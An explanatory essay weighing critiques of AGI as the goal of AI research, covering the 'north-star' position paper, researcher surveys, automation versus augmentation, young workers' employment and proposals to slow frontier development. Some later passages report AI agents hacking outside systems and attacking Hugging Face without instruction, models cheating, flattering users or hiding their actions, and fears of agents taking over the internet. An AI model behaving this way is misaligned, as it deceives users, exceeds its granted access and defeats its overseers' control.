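"Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research" describes a trap called the illusion of consensus, in which people hear a familiar term, assume that everyone means the same thing by it, and so never argue about what the goal should be. The paper contrasts AGI with fairness. Researchers who study fairness know that its mathematical definitions can conflict and that choosing between them means choosing between values, so they debate the choice openly. News reports, marketing and research papers often mention AGI without that debate.

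Eryk Salvaggio, one of the sixteen authors, gives an example in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (2025). He follows the definitions of AGI in a conversation between the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI. An early definition was a system that does "basically anything a human being could do behind a computer", only better. They later seemed to settle on systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs, which, Salvaggio points out, would include automated telephone switchboards. A government would make very different plans depending on which definition it used.

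Vagueness also weakens experiments, a trap Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call supercharging bad science. If a concept is loose enough, almost any result can count as progress towards it and no result counts against it. They cite a 2022 paper that presented a model's ability to link particular objects with their wider visual context as evidence of "imagination". The ability may be real without being the same thing people do when they imagine. This is a problem of external validity, which is whether a measurement captures the real-world thing it is meant to. A narrower claim would have been easier to test. For example, the researchers could have predicted that the model would identify half-hidden objects more accurately when it saw the whole scene, which would have been proved wrong if accuracy had stayed the same.

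The paper also argues that AI researchers confuse engineering with science. An engineer needs to know whether something works, while a scientist also needs to know whether it works for the reason proposed. Salvaggio gives the example of a bridge, whose ability to bear weight does not confirm a theory that bridges understand gravity. Researchers also confuse exploratory research, which looks for ideas worth testing, with confirmatory research, which tests an idea chosen in advance. If they notice something striking in a model and then report it as though they had predicted it, their evidence looks stronger than it is. The goal of AGI makes this easier because researchers can describe so many different findings as steps towards it.

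### Values, money and luck

Some goals look purely technical although choosing them requires a political or ethical judgement. The authors call this trap presuming value-neutrality, and one of their examples is "universal intelligence", a measure that Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. It rates an agent by the reward it can expect in every environment that a computer program can describe:

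Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V is the reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. The sum covers all the environments and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. An environment that takes ten extra bits to describe gets about a thousandth of the weight.

The formula gives simple worlds more weight than complicated ones, regardless of how much each matters to people, so it is less neutral than it looks. A hospital ward takes far more bits to describe than a game of noughts and crosses, so skill on the ward adds far less to the score. The weighting is explicit, though, so critics can challenge it. Narrower goals also involve value judgements. A hospital that uses AI to shorten waiting times has to decide which patients should wait less. But with a narrower goal, it is easier to identify the people affected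 and ask them.

"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" uses the term "goal lottery" for cases in which incentives or luck, rather than merit, lead researchers to adopt a goal. It cites the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who argued in 2021 that deep learning revived in the 2010s thanks to the spread of hardware suited to parallel processing. Incentives can have a similar effect, because researchers gain money and reputation from top scores on popular benchmarks, even though the scores are often a poor guide to how a model performs in use. Test questions can leak into the training data, and developers can tune a model to the test. The paper raises concerns even about Chollet's ARC puzzles, which he meant to encourage new approaches, arguing that publicity has turned them into another leaderboard for companies to climb.

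However, a goal can have lucky or commercial origins and still be a good one. Deep learning, for example, benefited from luck and turned out to be very useful. The paper defines a goal lottery as a trap only when the winning goal lacks merit, so it needs a separate argument that AGI lacks merit. Its best one is that OpenAI's definition of AGI reduces many scientific and social considerations to economic value. That objection doesn't apply to Chollet's definition, which concerns learning.

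### Systems without a defined scope

Programmers speak of "technical debt" when a shortcut saves work now but creates more later. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues coined "generality debt" for decisions that developers postpone because they expect a flexible tool to handle anything. They list eight meanings of generality in machine learning, including the range of tasks a system performs, its ability to learn new ones and its performance on data it was not trained on. A team whose only goal is a "more general" model has not decided which of these to improve or who needs the improvement.

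"Holistic" benchmarks illustrate the problem. They are supposed to measure broad ability, but most are collections of separate tests. Each test may measure its own task well, but the tasks may not match what users need. Salvaggio sees the same problem in energy policy, where some experts accept rising electricity use in the hope that AGI will later work out how to solve the climate crisis.

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made a related engineering objection in 2024. Engineers normally test a product under standard operating conditions, those in which they promise it will work. A pump has a maximum pressure and temperature, and a program that checks photographs for skin cancer might have a list of suitable cameras and a range of skin tones on which doctors have tested it. According to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, Gebru and Torres argue that such testing is hard for a system advertised as a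 "universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment".

The more kinds of use a system has, the more testing it needs. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers need about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure, and the result covers only the kind of use they sampled. A system with ten distinct kinds of use would need about 30,000 trials, and one with 10,000 would need about 30 million. Testers can skip some of these trials when different uses fail for the same reasons, but they have to establish that first.

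Supporters of general systems have two good replies. First, people can test a general tool for each specific use. A computer manufacturer tests the processor against its specification, not against every program it might run, and a hospital tests the software it plans to use. The hospital could likewise test a general-purpose model on its own patients' records before relying on it. Second, evaluators can partly test generality itself by sampling unfamiliar tasks, as ARC-AGI-3 does with its games.

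The first reply works for a hospital with a technical staff, but it makes the customer do the testing instead of the developer. It does not help a person who asks a chatbot about a rash, since nobody has tested the model for that purpose. Testing on unfamiliar tasks works only if the sampled tasks resemble later use, and success at games is weak evidence that a model can give good advice about rashes. Gebru and Torres's objection is therefore strong against selling a system for every purpose, but weaker against studying general intelligence in a laboratory, where researchers can control the conditions and no one depends on the result.

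### Who takes part

The last trap, normalized exclusion, concerns the people who have no say in what AI research is for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe several ways this happens. Developers rarely consult the communities their products affect. They also undervalue other disciplines, for example by making claims about intelligence without engaging with debates in psychology and cognitive science. And the computing power needed for leading research is so expensive that even top universities have only a fraction of what large companies use.

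Their best-known example of exclusion is image-recognition software that mistook Black people for gorillas, a fault that the press reported in 2015 and that was still occurring more than eight years later. They believe AGI makes exclusion worse because its supporters promise a system for everybody while a small group decides how to build it. Salvaggio notes that labour unions have had little input into AGI, although most people agree that transforming work is one of its aims. He also suspects that the field mostly attracts people who already believe in AGI, since few students would train for a career they thought impossible or undesirable.

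### Specificity, pluralism and inclusion

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make three recommendations, the first of which is to set more specific goals. When a goal is vague, the people building the system decide the details, and they can do so in their own favour while outsiders believe they have agreed to something else. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author, used to work at a company that made assistive technology. She told Hendrix that the goal there was to help people, which required thinking critically about what the technology did for them, and that enthusiasm for AGI displaces such thinking. A team helping people who cannot speak could, for instance, aim to double the number of words its users communicate per minute without increasing errors, and users could tell whether it had succeeded.

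Pluralism means supporting many worthwhile goals and several routes to each. Funders and companies would spread computing power more evenly instead of devoting most of it to AGI. The paper cites research suggesting that groups solve problems better when their members take different approaches. It accepts that an emergency such as climate change may call for strong agreement on a goal, but objects to assuming from the start that AI research needs the same unity.

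They also want more people to help set the goals, including users, specialists from other fields, people affected by the research and the workers who label training data. They argue that this would make the research better as well as fairer, because outsiders notice problems that experts miss.

These recommendations would be harder to follow together than the paper suggests. A larger and more varied group will often struggle to agree on a specific goal, and may settle on vague wording that everyone can accept. Pluralism leaves open how a funder should divide a limited budget. Ten equal grants might all be too small for an experiment that needs a lot of computing power, and an even split can give weak projects as much money as strong ones. The recommendations would help a funder avoid betting everything on one approach, but the funder would still need a way to compare a better weather forecast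 with a better speech aid.

### Would a better definition be enough?

One response to the six traps is to keep AGI as the goal but define it more carefully, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues take this seriously. They credit Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind, who proposed the graded levels of AGI, with separating disagreements about goals from disagreements about predictions and risks. The levels could also help regulators by linking each grade of ability to specific risks, much as the standard levels of driving automation do. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out a version of AGI that avoids the traps.

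They still reject the alternative. They argue that people often adopt AGI as a goal because they want one large vision to unite the field, and that this wish conflicts with having many specific goals, however AGI is defined. This is a good argument against making AGI the organising goal of the whole field, but not against having some AGI projects among many others, which a consistent pluralist should allow.

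They also argue that "intelligence" and "generality" carry too much cultural weight for a definition to control how people use them. Both words sound beneficial in almost any context, so people can project utopias or disasters onto AGI and use those visions to ask for money and power. The launch of GPT-6 Astra in 2026 supports this, because the leaders of OpenAI and Nvidia announced the arrival of AGI without using any of the careful definitions that had been available for years. But the same complaint applies to "artificial intelligence", a term the authors continue to use.

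Finally, they believe that people who pursue AGI lose sight of human needs. If the field insists on an overarching goal, they propose "the support and benefit of human beings". This is even less specific than AGI. Researchers can at least compare a model with the median skilled adult on a set of tasks, but no comparable test shows that a system benefits human beings in general. Their opponents also say they want to benefit people. OpenAI promises in its charter that AGI will benefit all of humanity, and Amodei supports powerful AI because he expects it to cure diseases.

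The proposal makes more sense as a check on other goals. The paper notes that good methods exist for finding out whether a technology meets the needs of patients, customers or scholars. It also calls for democratic discussion of what counts as a benefit, with developers accountable to the people who take part. On this reading, a team would choose a specific goal and then have to show that it helps somebody. That would be a useful requirement, but an AGI project could meet it too. The paper would need to show that AGI projects fail it more often than others do, and it makes no such comparison.

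### Does talk of AGI cause the faults?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that talk of AGI aggravates faults that already exist. Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix, in a discussion of the paper's section on bad science, that every problem in it exists independently of AGI and that vague language makes the problems much worse. Even this modest claim depends on comparing research that aims at AGI with similar research that doesn't. The paper supports the claim with plausible mechanisms and examples, which show that AGI and the faults occur together but cannot show how much AGI contributes to the faults.

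Some of the examples suggest that AGI contributes little. The image software that mistook people for gorillas had a narrow job, as do the predictive policing and hiring tools that the paper criticises elsewhere. The expert-systems bubble also counts against the paper's argument. It grew around specialised programs, so narrow goals evidently do not protect a field from hype.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scholarly society, surveyed AI researchers about hype. *AI Perception vs. Reality* (2025), a chapter of the resulting report, chaired by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, summarises the results. Among those who answered the questions on hype, 79% disagreed that the public perception of AI matched reality. When asked how the mismatch was hindering research, 74% chose the answer that hype was driving the direction of research. This gives some support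 to the idea of a goal lottery. However, only 36% of respondents chose to answer this part of the survey. The question also presupposed that the mismatch was doing harm, and it concerned hype about AI in general.

A larger survey connects hype more directly with beliefs about AGI. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to name the one thing that worried them most about AI. Of those who did not think AGI was inevitable, 10% named hype, compared with 2% of those who did. Believing that AGI is inevitable might make people less alert to exaggeration, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would expect, or people already alert to exaggeration might be less inclined to believe it. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

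An experiment could test whether the AGI label lowers reviewers' standards. Researchers would give all the reviewers the same finding, but describe it to half of them as a step towards AGI and to the rest as an improvement on a named task. If the first group accepted weaker evidence, the label would be doing harm.

Until someone runs such a test, the case is stronger for some traps than for others. The illusion of consensus and generality debt both depend on vagueness, so a goal as vague as AGI probably makes them worse. Exclusion and the pursuit of high benchmark scores have other causes, including the price of computing and the rewards for publishing, so they would probably continue even if everyone stopped talking about AGI.

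### The political objection

Alex Hanna, a sociologist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, made a more openly political case against AGI in 2025. They argue that the promise of AGI mainly helps technology companies gain money and influence, and distracts from needs people already have.

In an interview with Hendrix, Mitchell made a similar point about the launch of Stargate, a data-centre project, at the White House in January 2025. Masayoshi Son, who heads the investment company SoftBank, told President Trump there to expect AGI within his term. Mitchell said that powerful people use the term to make whatever technology they already want to build sound good. Salvaggio worried in the same interview that a machine that "solved" politics would end democracy, because democracy consists partly of arguing about what to do. He added that many developers don't intend to build such a machine but might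 do so anyway because their goal is so loose.

Supporters of AGI can reply that a goal may be sound even if powerful people profit from it. Vaccines work even though their makers profit from them. Supporters can also say that companies don't need the term to attract money, since most large firms discuss AI in their annual reports without mentioning AGI. And wanting AGI does not commit anyone to letting a machine or a company govern. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 82% of respondents to the AAAI survey thought AGI should be under public control if private companies develop it.

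These replies show that the political objection cannot settle whether AGI is worth pursuing. It is more useful when a company asks a government for subsidies or lighter regulation because AGI is coming. Officials can then ask what the system will do, for whom and by when. Salvaggio gives policymakers much the same advice. To those who value AGI because it inspires scientists, he replies that public health and the climate already offer plenty of ambitious problems.

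### What AI researchers say they want

People often cite the AAAI survey as evidence that AI researchers prefer goals other than AGI. The results appeared in March 2025, with a report by a panel of 24 experienced researchers (AAAI 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

O'Donovan and colleagues quote the report's summary that 77% of respondents prioritise "designing AI systems with an acceptable risk-benefit profile" over "the direct pursuit of AGI", which 23% preferred. Many people want both, and someone who hopes for AGI could still put acceptable risks first. Few people would say that they prefer an unacceptable balance of risks and benefits. The word "direct" may also have put off respondents who expect AGI to emerge from other work. The result shows which aim people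 put first when they have to rank the two, but not that 77% oppose AGI or would choose the many specific goals that Blili-Hamelin and his co-authors recommend.

Other answers in the survey suggest that respondents agreed more than a forced choice shows. When the section on reasoning asked about general and specialised abilities separately, 89% of those who answered considered a focus on human-level reasoning valuable or essential, and 92% said the same of reasoning in particular domains. The Decoder also reports that 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place. Most respondents apparently wanted the field to continue both kinds of work carefully.

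The 77% may come from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose robots and other embodied AI. If about 36% answered the questions on AGI, the same share as for hype, the result would come from roughly 170 people. Chance alone could then move it by about six percentage points either way, which would still leave a large majority. A bigger concern is that people with strong views on AGI may have been more likely to answer.

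O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed a much larger sample, 4,260 researchers, in June and July 2024, though only 7.6% of those invited took part. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that AGI was inevitable and 24% disagreed. This does not contradict the AAAI result, because researchers can believe that AGI will come and still want to work on something else. The survey did not define AGI, so those who agreed may have had different things in mind. Respondents also clearly supported government funding for AI in healthcare and education, and most thought that industry had too much influence over research priorities. These views are closer to what the position paper recommends, although respondents were not asked to choose between those fields and AGI.

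In the AAAI survey's other well-known result, as quoted by Salvaggio, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. That prediction looks less secure after the 2026 gains on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath than it did in March 2025. But it was about scaling up the methods of early 2025, and some of the success of later systems such as Astra also comes from new software around the model. The panel listed continual learning and lasting memory of events among the weaknesses of the systems of the time, and memory is still Astra's likely weak point.

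A related prediction has held up less well. AAAI found that 62% of respondents expected a system to need at least half of its techniques to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic, to reach human-level reasoning. Models built mainly on neural networks now solve research-level mathematics problems. The programs that these models write and run could count as symbolic techniques, but they probably do not make up half of the system.

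The preference for an acceptable balance of risks and benefits is different because it is a priority, and better models cannot prove a priority wrong. Those models might have made the same researchers keener on AGI or more worried about its risks, but only a new survey could show which.

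## The case for AI that complements people

A goal can be specific and still be bad. A company that sets out to replace a call centre's staff, for example, has a clear goal and can easily tell whether it has succeeded. Some economists and computer scientists object to AGI as a goal, however precisely it is defined, because it makes matching people the target. They would judge an AI system by what it lets people do that they could not do before.

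### The Turing Trap

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by whether its written answers could pass for a person's. In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that researchers have pursued imitation ever since and now pursue it too hard. He distinguishes automation, where a machine does what people already do, from augmentation, where it helps people do something new. Workers whom a machine can imitate have little bargaining power because their employer can replace them, while workers who are still needed and become more productive with the machine can insist on a share of the gains.

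Brynjolfsson accepts that an automated economy could be very rich and share its wealth. But he warns that people who lived on their share would depend on whoever controlled the machines, and would have little economic or political leverage if the payments stopped. He also points out that an employer cannot own what an experienced nurse knows, and she takes it with her when she leaves. Once the same knowledge is in software, a company can own, copy and sell it.

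He also thinks AI that imitates people creates less value than AI that complements them. If Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend, had automated every job in Greece 3,500 years ago, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and the goods and treatments of their time, such as clay pots and bloodletting, but nothing like modern medicine. Most of the value created since then came from new goods and services, and 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. New technology can also increase employment in an existing job. Jet engines made pilots far more productive, and demand for flights grew so much that airlines hired more pilots.

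In Brynjolfsson's thought experiment, machines herd sheep, weave tunics and repair carts, but none of them invents anything. Supporters of AGI such as Amodei want machines that make discoveries, and a machine that matched the best inventors would have moved Greece beyond clay pots. This part of the essay is therefore a good argument against imitating routine labour, but it gives little reason not to automate research. The bargaining argument doesn't have this weakness, since workers become easier to replace as machines learn to do more.

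Brynjolfsson directs his criticism at "human-like" AI. He points out that AGI, taken literally, would cover every problem that any person, animal or machine can solve, so it would not be human-like at all. His argument applies most directly to economic definitions of AGI, like OpenAI's.

### A job with four tasks

A small example shows when AI raises a worker's pay. Suppose an assessor handles insurance claims for an agency. Each claim involves four tasks, which take her an hour each: she interviews the claimant, collects the documents, decides how much the policy covers and writes the decision. She completes ten claims in a 40-hour week. The agency charges $200 for each, so she brings in $2,000. She could earn $800 a week in a job that needs no training. Trained assessors are scarce, so without her the agency would earn nothing from these claims. If she and the agency split evenly whatever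 they gain by working together, her wage is

outside pay + ½ × (revenue − outside pay − what the agency could make without her).

That gives 800 + ½ × 1,200, or $1,400 a week.

If AI lets her do every task in half the time, and we ignore what it costs, she completes 20 claims, revenue doubles and her wage rises to $2,400. If AI instead takes over two of the tasks, she again spends two hours on each claim and completes 20, but her wage depends on which tasks remain. If AI collects the documents and writes the decisions, the agency still needs someone with the training to judge the claims, so she also earns $2,400. If AI judges the claims and writes the decisions, anyone can do the remaining tasks. The agency can then hire an untrained person for $800, so she cannot ask for more than that.

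| | Claims a week | Revenue | Her wage | Agency keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | $2,000 | $1,400 | $600 |
| AI doubles her speed at every task | 20 | $4,000 | $2,400 | $1,600 |
| AI takes two tasks, and the rest need training | 20 | $4,000 | $2,400 | $1,600 |
| AI takes two tasks, and anyone can do the rest | 20 | $4,000 | $800 | $3,200 |
| AI takes all four tasks | 20 | $4,000 | No job | $4,000 |

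Output is the same in every row with AI, but the assessor's wage ranges from $2,400 to nothing. Automating part of a job can be as good for the worker as assistance if the rest is hard for others to do. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) summarises a similar point by David Autor and Neil Thompson: technology that replaces the inexpert tasks in a job may reduce employment but raise wages, while technology that replaces the expert tasks may lower wages.

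This makes the distinction between automation and augmentation less useful than it appears. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) calls the distinction vague, under-tested and only weakly supported by economic history. Brynjolfsson concedes in a note that it is clear in theory but can be "trickier in practice". A better question is whether the employer still needs the worker's particular skills.

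Even AI that assists workers may not raise their pay, because customers have to want the extra output. If the price of a claim fell to $100, the faster assessor would earn $1,400 again and customers would get the whole benefit. And if 100 assessors could double their output but demand rose by only a fifth, 60 of them could do all the work.

Generality matters in the example for two reasons. First, most jobs are partly protected from automation because they contain some task that machines cannot do. Brynjolfsson notes that an AI system that reads mammograms well still leaves a radiologist with 26 other tasks, such as comforting patients, and that his earlier research on 950 occupations found none in which machine learning could do everything. AGI would remove much of that protection. Second, AGI would reduce the $800 that the assessor could earn elsewhere because, unlike a specialised claims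 system, it could also do many of those other jobs.

### Whether AGI would be an event

In May 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor questioned whether building AGI would matter in the way people expect. Their AI Snake Oil essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, compares AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because its explosion would show everyone that the project had succeeded, and success had an immediate impact on the war and on world politics. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that achieving AGI would be neither observable in this way nor immediate in its impact.

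They think AGI is hard to observe because its importance lies in its effects, while a developer can test only the system. OpenAI's definition, for instance, depends on how well AI performs across the economy, which depends on what people allow it to do. If a country forbids AI to run large medical experiments on people, no AI there can outperform a medical researcher, however capable it is. Laboratory tests avoid this problem but encourage the tuning that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticise.

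Narayanan and Kapoor expect no immediate impact from AGI because businesses take a long time to put inventions to use. Companies have to develop products, train staff and reorganise work, and laws have to change. Electricity, computing and the internet took decades to spread through the economy. Growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3% a year, and it transformed society because it continued for so long. Meanwhile, people move to tasks that machines have not yet taken over. They therefore advise governments to help firms adopt AI safely and to drop the idea of a Manhattan Project for AGI, since nobody could tell how much to spend on it or when it had finished.

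Narayanan and Kapoor respond to fears about catastrophe by arguing that people confuse capability with power. Capability is how well a system performs its tasks, while power is its ability to change the world around it, which depends on the access and authority that people give it. Amodei's description of "powerful AI" mixes the two, since it includes proving theorems, which takes capability, and ordering materials or directing experiments, which also takes access and authority. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that people can keep supervising even a very capable system, and that commercial incentives and regulation will encourage them to do so.

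The dispute over whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI supports the point about observability. The claim about impact is harder to assess, because a few months of evidence cannot refute a prediction about decades. Mathematics, which needs no clinical trials, may be an exception to that claim, and so may AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor allowed that recursive self-improvement could lead to sudden changes and called for early warnings of it. OpenAI's "high" self-improvement rating for GPT-6.2 Astra is such a warning. The rating concerns one specific ability, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the label "AGI" adds little.

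The argument about power has held up less well. In The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, the economist Daron Acemoglu recounts how agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside systems in 2026. The distinction between capability and power remains useful because developers still decide what access an agent gets. But a capable agent can gain access that its developers did not mean to give it, so they have to do more than decide that it will remain a tool.

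### Acemoglu's case for narrower applications

In his October 2026 article, Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, blames the incidents on how companies train their models. He disagrees with those who took the incidents as a sign that AI was becoming too intelligent to control. Companies use reinforcement learning to improve scores for user approval, completed tasks or benchmark results, and a model can raise these scores by cheating, flattering users or hiding what it has done. He compares the result to a car with an impressive engine but no working brakes or steering.

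Acemoglu suspects that pursuing generality makes this worse. Companies train one model for coding, then legal work, then mathematics, and each round changes the whole model. A habit that raises its score in one field could then distort its behaviour in others. He calls this "distorted intelligence" and recommends applications for particular domains, each with simple measures tailored to it. If a system did only legal work, he reasons, optimising it for a legal measure should not cause wider problems. Such an application could still use part of a large general model.

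Acemoglu admits that nobody can know whether his diagnosis is right, because the models are too complex and opaque. One of his own examples also suggests that specialisation is not enough. He says social media did harm because companies pursued fast growth and a few narrow measures, but the systems that choose posts are specialised and would still have needed better measures. Researchers could test the rest of his claim by training copies of one model, some for a single field and some for several, and comparing how often each cheats on unfamiliar tasks. Until then, the link between generality and distortion is a hypothesis, though his proposal is a reasonable way to limit the damage from a bad measure.

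### China's AI Plus policy

China's government, for example, has organised its policy around the use of AI. In August 2025 the State Council (2025), China's cabinet, issued its opinions on the "Artificial Intelligence+" initiative, usually called AI Plus. China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025) lists the six fields they cover: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's well-being, governance and global cooperation. The penetration rate of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices should exceed 70% by 2027, according to the translation by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. The State Council also promises new jobs and a share of the benefits for everyone.

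In Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, Gong Ke said that the policy document never mentions AGI and emphasises spreading AI through production and daily life. He added that this did not mean the government failed to see AGI's importance. Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended a similar approach three months earlier. They thought America's advantage over China lay in conditions that help firms adopt AI, such as cloud computing and workforce training.

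The contrast with the United States is easy to overstate. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes an American obsession with the race to AGI, but Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that Beijing is pursuing AGI alongside wide adoption of AI. It quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, who called superintelligence the ultimate goal. AI Plus therefore shows that a state can set targets for AI use without making AGI its headline goal, but not that China has given up on AGI.

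Widespread use also doesn't mean that AI complements workers, since a factory that replaces its staff with robots raises adoption too. Harvard D3 describes the American approach, despite its fixation on AGI, as treating AI mainly as a tool to amplify cognitive work, while China puts it into factories and logistics. If that is right, the United States may be doing more to assist office workers, even though it talks more about AGI. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, suggests that productivity per worker would be a more useful measure than the number of robots. It also warns that local governments short of money are joining in while many Chinese AI companies struggle to make a profit.

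Profit is also a poor substitute. Nvidia's Jensen Huang proposed asking whether AI does useful work and generates "profitable tokens". TechRadar objected that scams are profitable, and so is replacing staff with a much worse but far cheaper system. People who want to judge AI by its usefulness still have to say who should benefit.

### What has happened to young workers

If AI weakens the position of workers it can imitate, the effect should appear in employment data. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen look for it in records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Their August 2026 update follows firms that together employ between 3.5 and 5 million people, from January 2021 to June 2026. They rank occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could help with or perform, and compare the more exposed occupations with the less exposed.

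They found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with a gap of 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

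Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Base pay changed little, so the fall in wages described in the claims example has not appeared, though the data omit bonuses and shares. Pay may have held steady because employers are slow to change it, or because some workers lost routine tasks while others lost expert ones.

The update also compares replacement with assistance, using Anthropic's data on whether people hand tasks over to its model Claude or work on them with it. In occupations where handing over was more common, young workers' employment grew more slowly, by about ten percentage points for each standard deviation (a measure of how much occupations typically differ). In occupations where Claude more often assisted people, employment grew slightly faster for workers over 40, with no clear effect on the young. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suggest that AI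 replaces textbook knowledge, which is most of what beginners have, and complements knowledge from experience.

These results are what the Turing Trap would predict, but they are not proof, and the authors present them as descriptive. When they allow for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 percentage points to nine. They note that education may be a rival explanation or part of how AI has its effect. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 percentage points in the ADP data but only about two in a national survey, a gap small enough that it could be chance. Their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, adds that estimates which allow for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how the authors set up the analysis.

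#### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think remote work explains more of the decline. Beginners need supervision and learn from colleagues, both of which are harder at a distance, so a firm whose staff work from home has a reason to prefer experienced people. Exposure to AI and suitability for remote work are also closely related, with a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 means identical rankings. Researchers who measure only AI exposure could therefore mistake the effect of remote work for the effect of AI.

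Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Considered separately, AI and remote work each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the share of new hires going to juniors. When they considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply, often to a level that chance could explain. The timing also favours remote work as the explanation, because junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT (Forked Lightning, *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*). The economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings for new workers in occupations suited to remote work and no consistent harm from AI exposure (Temple University, 2026).

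Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that allowing for remote work barely changes their result, reducing it from 18 percentage points to 15. Young workers also did worse in AI-exposed jobs that cannot be done from home, such as bank teller. When they followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could with payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a decline. They attribute the disagreement mainly to differences in data and definitions. The other study used online profiles and job advertisements, and one study defined juniors by age while the other used seniority. They also find almost no change when they allow for rising interest rates, an explanation they associate with Iscenko and Millet (2026), who had called the case for blaming AI flawed.

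Remote work can explain why firms prefer experienced staff, but it does not obviously explain why young workers fared worst where people hand tasks over to AI. ChatGPT, in turn, does not easily explain why the decline began so early. Both causes may have contributed, and research that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite found that firms that went remote were later more likely to adopt AI. Lambert and Schindler's study does not rule out strong effects of AI, since it covers only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025. The data justify concern about young workers, but they are much weaker evidence of how much of the 19% is due to AI.

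### Who chooses between assistance and replacement

Supporters of AGI can object that general-purpose models assist workers too. The Anthropic data support this. People used the same model to hand over tasks in some occupations and to support their own work in others, so a model's breadth does not determine which happens. But assistance can be temporary. A model that drafts decisions for the claims assessor to correct will replace her once its drafts no longer need correcting, unless something else in the job requires her skills. A developer whose declared aim is to build AI that outperforms people at most paid work is trying to reach that point.

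Another objection is that employers, rather than researchers, decide whether to replace anyone. Brynjolfsson recounts that Amazon combined people and machines to create a new kind of shop, when it could have put robot cashiers in ordinary bookshops. He agrees that business decisions matter but thinks researchers, managers and governments all lean towards replacement. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they know the task is possible. Managers find it easier to swap a machine into an existing process than to redesign the process, and labour is usually their largest cost. Governments add to the pressure through taxes. In 2021 the top US federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains. Firms also spend too little on training, because workers can take their new skills to a competitor.

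*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* argues instead that such incentives make the economic system, not the goal of imitation, responsible for the harm. This is largely right about wages. If replacing workers is cheaper, a firm will often do it with whatever technology it can buy, so changes to taxes and training would probably achieve more than a new research goal. Brynjolfsson himself recommends removing the incentives that favour automation and does not want to slow the technology down.

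Researchers still influence what firms can buy, partly through the tests they choose. Most benchmarks behind claims about AGI compare a machine working alone with people working alone. A test of assistance would also measure how well people do with the machine, and whether the two together do better than either alone. A developer could then find that the model that performs best on its own is not the one that helps people most.

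## The case for stopping short of AGI or limiting it

Blili-Hamelin and Brynjolfsson would object to AGI as a goal even if nobody ever reached it. Other critics want limits because they think developers can build AGI, perhaps within a few years. These critics now include the heads of some companies trying to build it.

These executives cite their own companies' experience. In the summer of 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents running inside a security test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Anthropic reported similar but less severe incidents. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model.

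The proposals range from a short wait between models to a permanent ban.

### Slowing down without stopping

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive makes the mildest proposal (Amodei, 2026). Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm it. He gives two reasons for slowing down. AI is increasingly helping to build its own successors, which he believes has made progress much faster since about the summer. He also fears that a more capable group of agents, as badly behaved as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months.

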